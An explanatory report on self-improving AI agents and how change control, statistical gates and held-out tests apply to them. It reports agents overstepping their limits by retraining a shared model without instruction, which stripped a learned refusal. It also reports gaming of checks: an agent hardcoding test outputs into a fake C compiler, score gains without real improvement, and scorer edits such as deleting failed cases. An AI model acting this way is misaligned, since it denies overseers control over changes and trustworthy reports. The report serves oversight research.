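Irregular varied the conditions and found that agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when there was a clear fix in the application itself. The more capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the repository suggested training. Agents were less reliable at producing a working replacement than at proposing one.

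Retraining also had two effects beyond the repair. The updated model could absorb sensitive information from its training material and later reproduce it without access to the original source. In another demonstration, the agent's retraining removed a refusal that the model had previously learned. Both effects reached every service and agent that ran on the shared model, and testing only the kelp translations would not have revealed either one.

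This looks more like ordinary problem-solving with the available tools than an agent out of control. The model lacked knowledge of an invented language, and fine-tuning is a normal way to add it. An engineer with the same permissions might have done the same thing, though ideally after asking somebody. The agents were also less inclined to retrain when an easier repair was available.

The experiment shows that the behaviour can occur, but not how common it is in real companies. Irregular built the environment, made the weights and the deployment path accessible to the agent, and chose a task on which the unmodified model failed completely. The finding matters most for organisations that host one open-weights model and use it for several jobs.

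The same gap exists at smaller scales, and some recent harnesses are designed to widen it. Schmid describes Pi, a harness with four built-in tools, in which everything else is an extension that the agent can write and load itself. DeepSeek's harness goes further by making almost every part replaceable, including the model, the sandbox and the loop that controls the agent. Schmid notes that this gives an agent more code to improve and more ways to weaken a permission boundary.

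In change control, impact analysis assumes that somebody knows what will change before the work begins. When the only instruction is an outcome, nobody does, so the edit scope has to set the limit in advance. Standing approval for "bug fixes" also becomes less reliable. The term used to describe a fairly predictable class of changes, but for an agent with Irregular's set of permissions it can cover anything from a corrected line of code to a new model. Irregular recommends controlling whether changing the model is within scope at all, and separately controlling how somebody evaluates and approves the resulting model. In its view, training and deployment can each be legitimate while the combination produces lasting changes that nobody authorised.

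### Changes that nobody can explain

It is obvious why the clinic's new line about British dates works. A loop might also move the line from the top of the prompt to the bottom and fix two more bookings. The clinic would welcome this, but nobody there could explain why it worked.

Plenty of older maintenance also relies on fixes that nobody can explain. Administrators restart servers to clear faults they never diagnose, and copy database settings because they worked somewhere else. With most code, though, somebody once knew why it was written that way. A team that merges a dependency update without reading it can usually find the developer who wrote it, or at least the release notes. When an automated loop generates a change and selects it by score, nobody may ever have known why the change works.

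Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that current AI systems have no special insight into their own workings. An agent may realise that its working memory is too small for a task and still not know how to enlarge it. It can give a plausible reason for every edit it proposes, but that reason is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it. One test is to delete each line of a prompt in turn and rerun the tasks. This takes 30 extra runs for a 30-line prompt, and it can still miss lines that matter only in combination.

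How much this differs from ordinary maintenance depends on the layer being changed. A reader can follow an edit to a file-editing tool, because code does what its instructions specify. A prompt is also readable, but its effect depends on the model, which isn't. Retrained weights can't be read at all. Irregular's agent moved its repair from code to weights.

Unexplained changes weaken any control that relies on predicting effects before release. The clinic's technician found the laboratory's list by noticing that two parts of the code read the same setting, but no one can trace a sentence in a prompt to its side effects in that way. Wider tests, monitoring after release and quick rollback then have to replace some of that analysis. If the model's developer replaces the model, somebody also has to retest every line that the loop kept for unknown reasons, because nobody can tell which ones still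 help.

However, all the usual controls still work at least partly. Teams have long relied on tests and rollback for software they only partly understood, and they rely on both more heavily when a loop makes the changes.

### Is a prompt part of the "self"?

Some of the argument over self-modification is about what counts as the "self". *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent at any moment by its assets (including memory, skills, tools and context), its architecture (including the harness and the way several agents work together) and its model parameters (the weights). Under the survey's definition, an agent is self-evolving if it uses its own experience to update any of these and does better later by reusing the update. The clinic's assistant would qualify if it had written the line about British dates itself and booked more accurately afterwards.

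Irregular uses "agentic self-modification" much more narrowly, to mean an agent changing the deployed model without an explicit instruction to do so. An agent that rewrote its entire prompt would not count. Lermen's usage is narrower still and goes back to a 2008 discussion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about an AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with.

Gorbachev's *Compound Agents Agenda* distinguishes where an agent's abilities are from what the agent would try to preserve or improve as its "self", two questions that these definitions treat as one. Most of an agent's abilities are in its weights, so anyone interested in capabilities should look there. What the "self" consists of is far less clear. The answer matters for predicting how future systems will behave, and Gorbachev says researchers know less about it than they should by now.

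Change control doesn't need to settle this question. A person who approves a new version of an agent wants to know whether it will behave differently, and editing a prompt can change its behavior even if the weights stay the same. Leaving prompts out would exempt nearly every loop that companies run today, but including them would mean that a rule written for dangerous, rapidly improving systems also applies to a program that rewords a booking assistant's instructions once a week.

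### Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, says it has achieved a version of recursive self-improvement. Cline's *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents* reports that a coding agent, started with a single prompt and a few nudges, worked on Cline's harness for 17 hours. The harness then scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the open model Kimi K3. Schmid reports an improvement from 69 to 79 of 89 tasks, and says the changes included better retries and better detection of endless loops. Cline had earlier applied the same method by hand to raise another model's score from 47% to 57%.

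Schmid classes the run as bounded self-improvement. In this scheme, iteration improves an output, such as a piece of code, while the agent stays the same. Self-improvement makes a lasting change to the agent, such as adding a tool, so that future tasks run on a different system. In recursive self-improvement, that change also makes the system better at making further improvements. Cline showed that its harness had become better at the benchmark's tasks, but Schmid points out that this doesn't show it had become better at finding the next change. It is also unclear which system improved itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol led the run and Kimi K3 was the model that benefited.

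Schmid then adds the condition that the system must also raise the standard by which it judges itself, so that later rounds face a harder test that it still can't cheat. In Hyperagents, the evolved meta agents built better graders in a field they hadn't worked in, which is some evidence of a better improver, but the evaluator stayed fixed, so the system doesn't meet the added condition. Schmid says that Hyperagents comes close but doesn't count it. There is a fair case that it should count under the opening definition alone.

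Lermen considers almost none of this recursive self-improvement. An AI that curates data, tunes parameters and tries to raise evaluation scores is doing automated research, much as human researchers do. In the narrow sense, the term requires a system that understands and directly edits its own thinking. Lermen expects such a system to lead very quickly to far more capable AI, and to have a better chance of keeping its goals intact because it would know how they are stored. Automated research would be slower, and each generation of AI would face the problem of aligning the next and could drift from the original goals. These arguments concern systems that don't exist yet, so they are hard to test. Harness editing falls between the two categories. The agent edits itself directly and gets fast feedback, but it can read and understand only the harness, and most of its ability is in the weights.

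According to Turing Post, most "self-improving" agents improve their prompts, tools, memory and code, while true recursive self-improvement would extend to the model-building process (data, architectures and training methods). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines it more broadly. Under its definition, an AI system improves its architecture, training process or underlying code enough to become "meaningfully more capable", then uses the improved version to make further improvements, and the gains compound. "Underlying code" could include a harness, and nobody has quantified "meaningfully".

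There are no agreed signals for when recursive self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause in development, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). IST, an American non-profit, began a project in August with a grant of $875,000 to look for such signals. The project's first essay, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, is about how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

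Running an optimiser repeatedly doesn't by itself establish recursive improvement. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The studies don't yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

These definitions matter most when somebody writes a rule. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. One of the red lines in their statement is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

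Read literally, the sentence covers much ordinary engineering. For example, a coding agent that gives itself a better search tool has improved itself. The signatories were worried about catastrophes, so they probably didn't have search tools in mind, but the sentence contains no threshold. It also doesn't specify whether "explicit human approval" means approving every change or whether starting a loop within fixed limits is enough. The word "assistance" favours the stricter reading, because a person who approves a process and then leaves isn't assisting with what it does afterwards.

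The words "should be able to" may be the most practical part of the Beijing wording. They require that a system be unable to improve itself unaided, which is stricter than instructing it not to. Irregular's agent had no instruction to retrain its model, but its permissions let it do so anyway. An organisation that took the wording seriously would start by restricting those permissions.

### Three systems compared

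The four proposed differences apply very differently to three systems that all make changes without a person at the last step. The systems are a dependency bot with standing approval to merge small updates, a prompt optimiser such as GEPA that can't alter its scorer, and an agent that edits its own harness and can also edit the program that scores it.

| Proposed difference | Dependency bot | Prompt optimiser, fixed scorer | Agent that can edit its scorer |
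|---|---|---|---|
| Changes selected for passing the test | Hardly; usually one candidate per release | Yes, from many candidates | Yes, and the agent can alter what counts as passing |
| Changed system makes the next change | No | No; new prompts build on old ones, but the optimiser stays the same | Yes |
| Agent chooses the method | No, it edits version numbers | Only the wording of the prompts | Yes, within its permissions |
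| Nobody may know why a change works | The release's developers usually know | Often | Often, and it may be unclear whether the change works at all |
| What the control must add | Little beyond existing tests and rollback | Tasks that played no part in selection | A scorer outside the edit scope |

The dependency bot is ordinary maintenance on every row. It has brought bad releases into many teams' projects, but a project's tests still provide an independent check, because a release's developers don't write it to pass those tests.

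The prompt optimiser differs from ordinary maintenance mainly in how it selects changes. The scope of its edits is narrow and its own procedure is fixed, so a person can approve the process in advance, much as they would a standard change. That person has to know that the winning prompt's score overstates its performance, and ask for it to be scored again on new tasks.

Ordinary controls stop working when an agent can edit its scorer. In the clinic's loop, fixing the dates raised the score from 41 to 45 out of 50, or 90%. Deleting the nine emails that the assistant first got wrong would have made it 41 out of 41, or 100%. A gate that compares percentages will rank the deletion above the fix. Running the tests more often or raising the pass mark doesn't help, because the deletion passes every time. Schmid concludes that the score is no longer evidence once an agent can edit its evaluator.

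This is a problem even if the agent has deleted nothing and made only honest repairs. Someone who sees a score of 100% can't tell from it whether the repairs were honest, and has to check the scorer and the test emails separately.

This is a difference in kind if judged by whether a control can still do its job, but it has little to do with language models. A simple script with permission to overwrite its own test results would raise the same problem, and an advanced agent that can't alter its scorer doesn't raise it in this form. Language models make it much more likely that the program will find the shortcut, and their users often give them broad permissions.

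In ordinary maintenance, the same programmer routinely edits both the code and its tests, but colleagues usually see both edits, and the programmer knows what the test is for. Tests also sometimes need to change. If the clinic stops taking Saturday appointments, some of the 50 correct answers become wrong, and a fixed evaluation set will penalise good versions of the assistant. Something therefore has to be able to change the scorer, and it should be a person, or a process that the loop can't edit.

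## Does passing the tests show that a change is an improvement?

The clinic's new line about British dates raised the prompt's score from 41 to 45 out of 50, and the gate kept it. Assume that the new prompt fixed four bookings and broke none. If the line had made no difference and those four results had changed at random, all four would have been improvements one time in 16. The score alone is therefore weak evidence. The clinic has better evidence for the line in its logs, where five of the failures involved day-first dates, which the line specifically addresses. A loop that keeps any change with a higher score doesn't use that evidence.

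A false promotion is a change that a loop keeps because of a good score on the evaluation set, even though the change does not improve performance in general. False promotions happen by chance even when the proposer does not game the tests.

### Three sources of false promotion

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three sources.

Picking the best of several candidates can make a change look like an improvement when it isn't one. Suppose the clinic's proposer writes eight new prompts, all exactly as good overall as the old one. Each gives a different result from the old prompt on 10 of the 50 emails, and each of those 10 results is equally likely to be better or worse. Any single prompt then has a 38% chance of outscoring the old one. If the eight vary independently, the chance that at least one does is about 98%, so a loop that keeps the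 top scorer will nearly always appear to find an improvement.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a useless change will pass by luck. If each round tests one useless change with a 5% chance of passing, the chance of accepting at least one over 50 rounds is 92%.

Both problems would occur even if the clinic collected 50 fresh emails for every round. Statisticians have standard remedies, and the simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the total risk over 50 tests below 5%, each test must meet a threshold of 0.1%.

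The remaining source is adaptive dependence, which arises when the loop reuses the same evaluation set and earlier results on it shape later proposals. Suppose the loop tries 100 small rewordings that make no real difference, records which ones happened to do well on the 50 emails, and combines those into one prompt. The combined prompt will probably do very well on the 50 emails and no better than the original on any others. Counting it as the 101st test doesn't correct for this, because the loop used the same 50 emails to build the prompt.

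### An error budget for the whole run

Sun and colleagues designed a gate called REUSE to control all three at once. It starts with a paired sign test, which compares a candidate with the current version on the same pass/fail tasks. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail don't help to separate them, so the test ignores those. Call a task a win if only the candidate passes it and a loss if only the current version does. If the candidate is no better, each of these tasks is at best a fair coin toss for it. With M wins and losses in total, the test calculates

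P(at least this many wins in M fair coin tosses).

For eight wins and no losses, that is 1/2⁸, or about 0.004. The gate keeps the candidate only if the probability is small enough, and what counts as small enough depends on the history of the run. Each comparison gets an error budget:

δ = α · w · v / (C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1))

- α is the total risk of error that the user accepts for the whole run, such as 0.05.
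- t is the current round, and p is the number of promotions so far.
- K is the number of candidates in each round.
- w = 1/(t(t+1)) is the share of the budget for round t. The shares for all possible rounds add up to 1.
- v = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) is the share for having made p promotions, and these shares also add up to 1.
- C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in a promotion.

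Each of the p promotions could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t−1, p) · K^p possible histories. Any of the K candidates in the current round could also pass by luck, which adds one more factor of K. In the version described here, half of δ goes to the sign test and half to a cautious estimate of how large the improvement is.

The table shows how many wins a candidate needs, assuming no losses, when α is 0.05.

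| Round | Earlier promotions | Candidates per round | Budget for the sign test | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00625 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.00078 | 11 |
| 50 | 0 | 8 | 0.0000006 | 21 |
| 50 | 5 | 8 | about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 61 |

In the first row, w and v are both ½, so δ is 0.0125 and half of it is 0.00625. Seven wins would have a probability of 0.0078, which is above that limit, so eight are needed. In the last row, the five earlier promotions could have happened in about 62 billion ways, and the budget has to cover all of them. Most of the increase in required wins comes from these five promotions, which add 40, while going from round 1 to round 50 adds 10.

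Real candidates also lose some tasks. In that last situation, if the two versions differ on 200 tasks, 165 wins against 35 losses would be enough.

The budget works only because the proposer receives no information from the evaluation set except which candidate, if any, the gate promoted. With eight candidates, that leaves nine possible outcomes per round. If the clinic's loop instead reported all eight scores, each from 0 to 50, there would be about 46 trillion possible reports per round. A proposer could use that extra information to fit its next candidates to the evaluation set. When the proposer receives only the decisions, the evaluation set can influence it only through their history. For any one fixed history, the candidates don't depend on the evaluation set, so an ordinary sign test is valid. Covering every possible history then amounts to a very large Bonferroni correction.

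The proposer can still learn freely from a separate development set, with full scores and logs.

In return, the user gets a guarantee that covers the entire run. With α at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion is a real improvement. This assumes that the evaluation set was drawn at random from the tasks the system will face and played no part in development. The guarantee doesn't cover later changes in those tasks, such as a clinic's patients starting to write different kinds of emails.

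A small organisation may be unable to meet this requirement. The clinic's assistant failed nine of its 50 emails, so no candidate could win more than nine. The line about British dates, with four wins, would fail REUSE in the first round. A candidate with eight wins would pass, but it would leave only one failure to fix, so no later candidate could win enough to pass.

Sun and colleagues show that this drawback is partly unavoidable. They construct a proposer that receives only the gate's decisions. It attaches meaningless tweaks to small real improvements, records which tweaks were accepted, and then submits all of those together. A gate whose threshold rises too slowly will almost certainly accept the combination, even though it is worthless. The proof covers a particular class of gates and uses graded scores, and no ordinary proposer would behave this way. Sun and colleagues also cite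 earlier work in which people reused benchmarks heavily but overfitted less than the worst case would suggest.

### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the gate on a program that used measurements such as elevation and soil type to predict whether a plot of land had one particular kind of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, the small language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings, such as its learning rate or which measurements it used. Sun and colleagues ran each method 30 times with different random seeds, using an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and then one of 10,000. They judged every promotion on another 50,000 examples that no method had seen, and called it false if accuracy on those examples did not rise.

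| Method, with 2,000 evaluation examples | False promotions | All promotions | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build on one of the four top scorers, keep any gain | 89 | 429 | 6.72 |
| Keep the best of the round's candidates | 75 | 390 | 7.04 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 4 | 193 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni correction | 0 | 38 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 0 | 97 | 7.02 |

REUSE cut the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero. With 10,000 examples, none of its 177 promotions were false. But the Bonferroni correction also produced no false promotions at either sample size, even though it doesn't account for adaptive dependence. The results therefore show that keeping every apparent gain is a bad rule, but not that adaptive dependence caused many of the false promotions.

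Much of REUSE's large lead over Bonferroni in accuracy seems to come from doing most of the work on the development set and saving the evaluation set for a few serious candidates. Its proposer drafted changes on the development set and submitted only the promising ones. In ten further runs with the standard settings, it used the evaluation set an average of only 4.3 times per run. This saves a lot of budget, since a fourth submission after three promotions, with one candidate, needs 14 wins instead of 61. When Sun and colleagues tried a version that used the evaluation set in every round, it averaged one promotion per run with 2,000 examples, slightly fewer than Bonferroni. A team could screen changes on a development set in the same way without using any of REUSE's mathematics.

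The false promotions did little damage here. Keeping the best candidate each round produced 75 of them but reached the same final accuracy as REUSE, and the worst one lowered accuracy by 0.89 points. On this task, the main benefits of REUSE were that people could trust each promotion and had far fewer changes to maintain.

The task is also convenient for testing because every example has a known answer, running thousands of them takes little compute, and a changed setting can't delete anybody's files. Agents have much smaller evaluation sets. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so requiring 61 wins would rule out nearly any change. Sun and colleagues name coding agents as a next step.

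### Scoring on new tasks

The usual safeguard for agents is to score the result on held-out tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports such a test on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The loop revised a harness using 45 tasks, 10 more were used to choose the best version, and another 34 were used for the final score. On those 34, the chosen harnesses scored between 1.4 points lower and 1.2 points higher than the original. Harnesses had clearly improved when they were scored on the loop's own tasks.

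This is a poor result for harness editing on that benchmark, though 34 tasks are too few to rule out a small gain. It conflicts with the better transfer results from the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, so the method and the tasks evidently matter. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which gains shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks. Its method mixes tasks from five benchmarks in each training batch, so that an edit has to suit all of them, and then tests the harness on five benchmarks not used in that training.

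A change can do well on new tasks from the same benchmark without being an improvement. The clinic's 50 emails might all come from patients who put the appointment date before any other date. A prompt that tells the model to take the first date in the email would do well on them, and equally well on 50 more emails from the same folder, but it would fail when a patient gives a date of birth first. *Bad Genius* (2026) calls such a rule a benchmark-wide shortcut and looks for it by keeping the held-out tasks but changing the conditions around them. If the new harness then loses most of its lead over the original, the lead depended on a quirk of the benchmark. This is a good test, but someone first has to guess which conditions might matter.

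### Fixing one task and breaking another

All the methods so far measure an average. A prompt that fixes ten bookings and breaks five improves the average, but the clinic may not want it.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate that checks for this kind of damage. When an agent's work stalls or gets worse, the system notifies the agent, which can write itself a new rule in plain language, such as a requirement to verify the target path before any destructive action. The rule takes effect provisionally while the gate tests it. The agent can't edit the gate, the scorer or the stored test cases.

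To test a rule, the gate replays up to three past failures of the same type and up to two protected cases, which are past sessions that went well on at least one measure. All scores run from 0 to 1. The gate keeps the rule only if the relevant score rises by at least 0.05 on at least one failure and no score falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case.

Tayebati and colleagues compared the same agent with and without this system in 16 pairs of runs, one for each combination of four models and four sets of tasks. The tasks covered everyday apps, the command line, and customer service for an airline and a shop. The average task-completion score was higher with the system in all 16 pairs. The clearest gain was from 0.701 to 0.723 on the app tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra. Only two gains had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Sixteen results in the same direction are still unlikely to be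 due to chance, but they support the system as a whole, including its alerts and additional work. With the system, total spending was 1.72 times as high, and runs took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

After replay, the gate promoted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 had not fixed their target. The other 211 had fixed it but made a protected case worse, and a gate that checked only the original failure would have kept them all. In total, 631 rules fixed their target, and a third of those caused other damage that the gate detected.

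That figure may be too low, because two protected cases cover very little of what an agent does, or too high, because agents vary from run to run. A session counts as protected because it went well, so a second run will tend to go a little worse even if the new rule is harmless. The same effect makes useless rules look good, since sessions are stored as failures because they went badly, and they will tend to go better next time. Replaying the cases without any new rule would show how large this effect is. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that a difference near the margin may be due to chance and that they didn't measure how often repeated replays agree.

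They also acknowledge that the gate can't detect damage to behaviour that no stored case exercises, and that its scores measure whether tasks get done, not whether the agent stays safe. Where replay is impossible, the gate only checks whether the failure recurs over the next three sessions, without any protected cases. Every command-line run was checked this way, and the gate never rejected a rule in any of them. The experiment also doesn't compare the gate with the same system accepting each new rule immediately and checking for damage only afterwards, which would show most directly what the gate adds.

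During development, the language models that scored the agent's work sometimes marked it down for reading its own notices and rules, which was harmless. In one sample, the graders criticized this in 14% of their explanations, and 31 scores were wrongly zero. Better instructions for the graders reduced these figures to 0.17% and one.

### Changes that pass one at a time

Rules that are fine separately can be harmful together. On the app tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent with the self-healing system was 0.017 ahead of the plain agent in the first quarter of the run and 0.016 behind in the last. Over that time, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and each had passed the gate. The rules may have contradicted each other, or there may have been so many that they crowded out more useful information, but Tayebati and colleagues can't tell which.

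Their system had a second check for this problem, which replayed all the stored cases under the full set of rules, but it missed the decline. The stored cases were past failures, while the decline was spread across all kinds of tasks and was smaller than the 0.05 drop that triggers the check. Replaying an old case may also fail to reproduce what the agent would look up in a live session with 70 rules.

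Tayebati and colleagues tested five runs for a trend, and this was the only one with a p-value below the usual 5% threshold, at 0.022. It would not be significant after correcting for the five tests. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent stayed ahead in every quarter of the same tasks while its rules grew from 10 to 47. Still, the possibility is plausible enough to be another reason to compare new versions with a much older one, on tasks the loop hasn't used.

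In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether a loop can build on its own earlier gains. They gave each of three methods 200 trial runs to improve the same starting agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then added 10 new hard tasks and scored the resulting agents on all 22. Finally, they gave each method another 200 runs to improve its agent on the full set.

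The methods were GEPA, which edited only the prompt here; Meta Harness, in which a coding agent edits the harness code; and RELAI-VCL, which can edit both and rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do.

| Agent | 12 original tasks, after first round | All 22 tasks, before second round | All 22 tasks, after second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% (unchanged agent) |
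| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi conclude that gains compounded only when the loop rejected changes that broke earlier successes. All three work for RELAI.ai, which makes the winning method, RELAI-VCL. Their experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Each agent tried each task twice, so a score on 22 tasks comes from 44 runs. GEPA's agent succeeded in 24 runs and the original agent in 25, while RELAI-VCL's second-round improvement was two more successful runs. The methods also differed in what they could edit, so the rule against breaking earlier successes may not explain the result.

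The edited prompts are more convincing evidence than the scores. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second, and the added text was mostly lessons for particular tasks. Anyone who read it could have predicted that it would help less with new tasks. RELAI-VCL instead added general steps, such as looking for a way to verify the work before declaring it finished. Briefly reading what a loop has written can usefully supplement a score from 44 runs.

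### A limit on what the loop can build

A longer prompt has more room for lessons that fit only the test. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) formalizes this intuition as a theorem. The theorem uses a standard measure of flexibility called VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of programs can sort into two groups in every possible way.

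A program can sort points on a line into two groups by whether a curve is above or below zero at each point. A straight line can sort any two points in every possible way, and each additional bend allows for one more point. A loop that adds a bend whenever this improves the fit will eventually sort 50 examples perfectly, even if half the labels are wrong. A perfect score is then no evidence that the program has learned anything.

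The theorem concerns every version of the system that the loop could ever produce. If the VC dimension of that collection has a fixed limit, enough data guarantees performance close to the best in the collection, whatever the tasks look like. Without a limit, no amount of data can guarantee this, though the system might still do well, as very flexible models often do in practice. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say explicitly that they don't claim otherwise.

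From this they derive a "two-gate" rule. A change must pass both parts:

- The error rate on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth having, and ε is an allowance for chance.
- The changed system must stay within a collection of possible systems that somebody fixed beforehand, with a VC dimension no higher than a chosen cap.

Apart from a constant factor, the allowance is

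ε = √((c + ln(1/q)) / n),

where c is the cap, q is the accepted risk that the allowance is too small, and n is the number of validation examples. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least τ. This also limits how many changes the loop can accept. If the clinic's assistant has a true error rate of 18% and τ is two percentage points, the loop can accept at most nine.

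The two-gate rule limits what the proposer can build, rather than what it can learn from the evaluation set, as REUSE does. Because ε covers every system in the collection at once, the same validation data can serve for many changes, as long as nobody has used it to choose the collection, the cap or the thresholds. A stricter condition in an appendix also requires fresh data or another safeguard if validation results have shaped the proposals.

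For a small evaluation set, the rule is even more demanding than REUSE. With a modest cap of 10, a 5% risk and the constant factor set to 1, the clinic's 50 emails give an ε of about 0.51, so the error rate would have to fall by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Reducing ε to 0.02 would take about 32,500 emails. There is also no accepted way to calculate the VC dimension of an agent with a prompt, a memory and a set of tools. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call the search for a usable substitute an open problem. A team could still apply the idea roughly by limiting the prompt's length or the number of active rules, and raising those limits only when it has more test data.

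The guarantee also fails if the agent can edit the gate. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin leave that problem unsolved.

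## Can a system learn to satisfy its tests without improving?

A loop can also keep a useless change because its score rewards the wrong thing. Suppose the clinic's scorer counts a booking as correct if the right date appears anywhere in the calendar entry. The proposer adds a line telling the model to write both readings of an unclear date, so 03/04 becomes "3 April or 4 March". The score rises even though the receptionist still doesn't know when the patient is coming.

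This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Unlike the chance errors of repeated testing, it doesn't show up when the system is tested on more data. The new prompt would do just as well on 5,000 fresh emails, and a strict statistical gate would accept it because the score has improved. Only a different measurement, such as whether each entry contains exactly one date, would show the problem.

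This can happen without the proposer intending it. The proposer may have added the line to handle unclear dates, and the gate kept it because it scored well.

### Software that passes its tests and fails in use

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far test results overstate the quality of software that coding agents write. Its 30 tasks range from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests that it can run repeatedly as it works, while a second set stays hidden.

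The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features, as real users would. The specification already requires the combinations, so a complete program passes both sets. The measure is simple:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores averaged roughly 43 to 48 points for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, under three different search methods. Weaker models had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000, although program size predicts the gap only loosely.

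The most blatant case came from a task to write a C compiler. One agent worked out the correct outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

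Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. On a database task, one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped records couldn't use columns that another part had joined.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Tests that combine features are harder, so an unfinished program would show a gap even if nobody had gamed the tests. The researchers also tested a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude had written under human supervision, using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The tests used in its development had never checked for that, so the 14.5-point gap was not the result of gaming. The median gap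 for unsupervised agents on the same task was 55 points.

The cause may not matter much to someone deciding whether to release the software, since the program fails either way, but it does affect the remedy. Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the database gap from 35 points to 9 but increased the C compiler gap by 25.

### More rounds of optimisation

An appendix to *SpecBench* contains an earlier study of agents that repeatedly improve existing code, a setup closer to the loops in this report. The study used three models from late 2025 and gave each run 100 steps.

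In the first part, the agents sped up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on the graphics chips used for AI. They saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. Zhao and colleagues then put the kernel into a full training program and measured whether training got faster. In the second part, agents worked on 10 problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, with a few visible test cases and a larger private set.

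The visible score improved without any real gain in 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench, the source of the GPU tasks, and in 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench. On KernelBench, the share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These last two figures are called the rate of reward hacking in the abstract, but the gap between visible and real success rates in the results section. The two measures are equal if every real gain also raised the visible score.

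Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the real improvements come in the early steps, and that later steps increasingly raise the score without improving the system. This is plausible, and it is a reason to be wary of running a loop for longer.

However, a result can count as reward hacking in the 73.8% without any cheating. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 0.5% faster, which is easy to lose in measurement noise. Such a kernel would count as reward hacking even though the agent had done exactly what it was asked. On ALE-Bench, the label covers programs that fitted a small set of test cases too closely, which is the same problem the previous section describes.

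The study also tested having the model review its own work for signs of reward hacking. When a review followed every new best score, the reward hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Reviews after a randomly chosen 15% of steps also helped on KernelBench, but reviews after 10% or 20% didn't. There is no obvious reason why 15% should be special, so some of the apparent benefit may be noise.

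### When a language model is the judge

A simple program can't check the answers to many tasks, so loops often use a language model to score them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes 11 ways this scoring failed over several months of running such loops on contract review, legal compliance and code quality.

One loop rewrote the instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5, and a gate promoted whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference ratings. One proposed version replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The model's answers then contained no ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a default of 3 for everything. Because the reference ratings were mostly near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Every part worked as designed, and the gate promoted the version with the placeholder.

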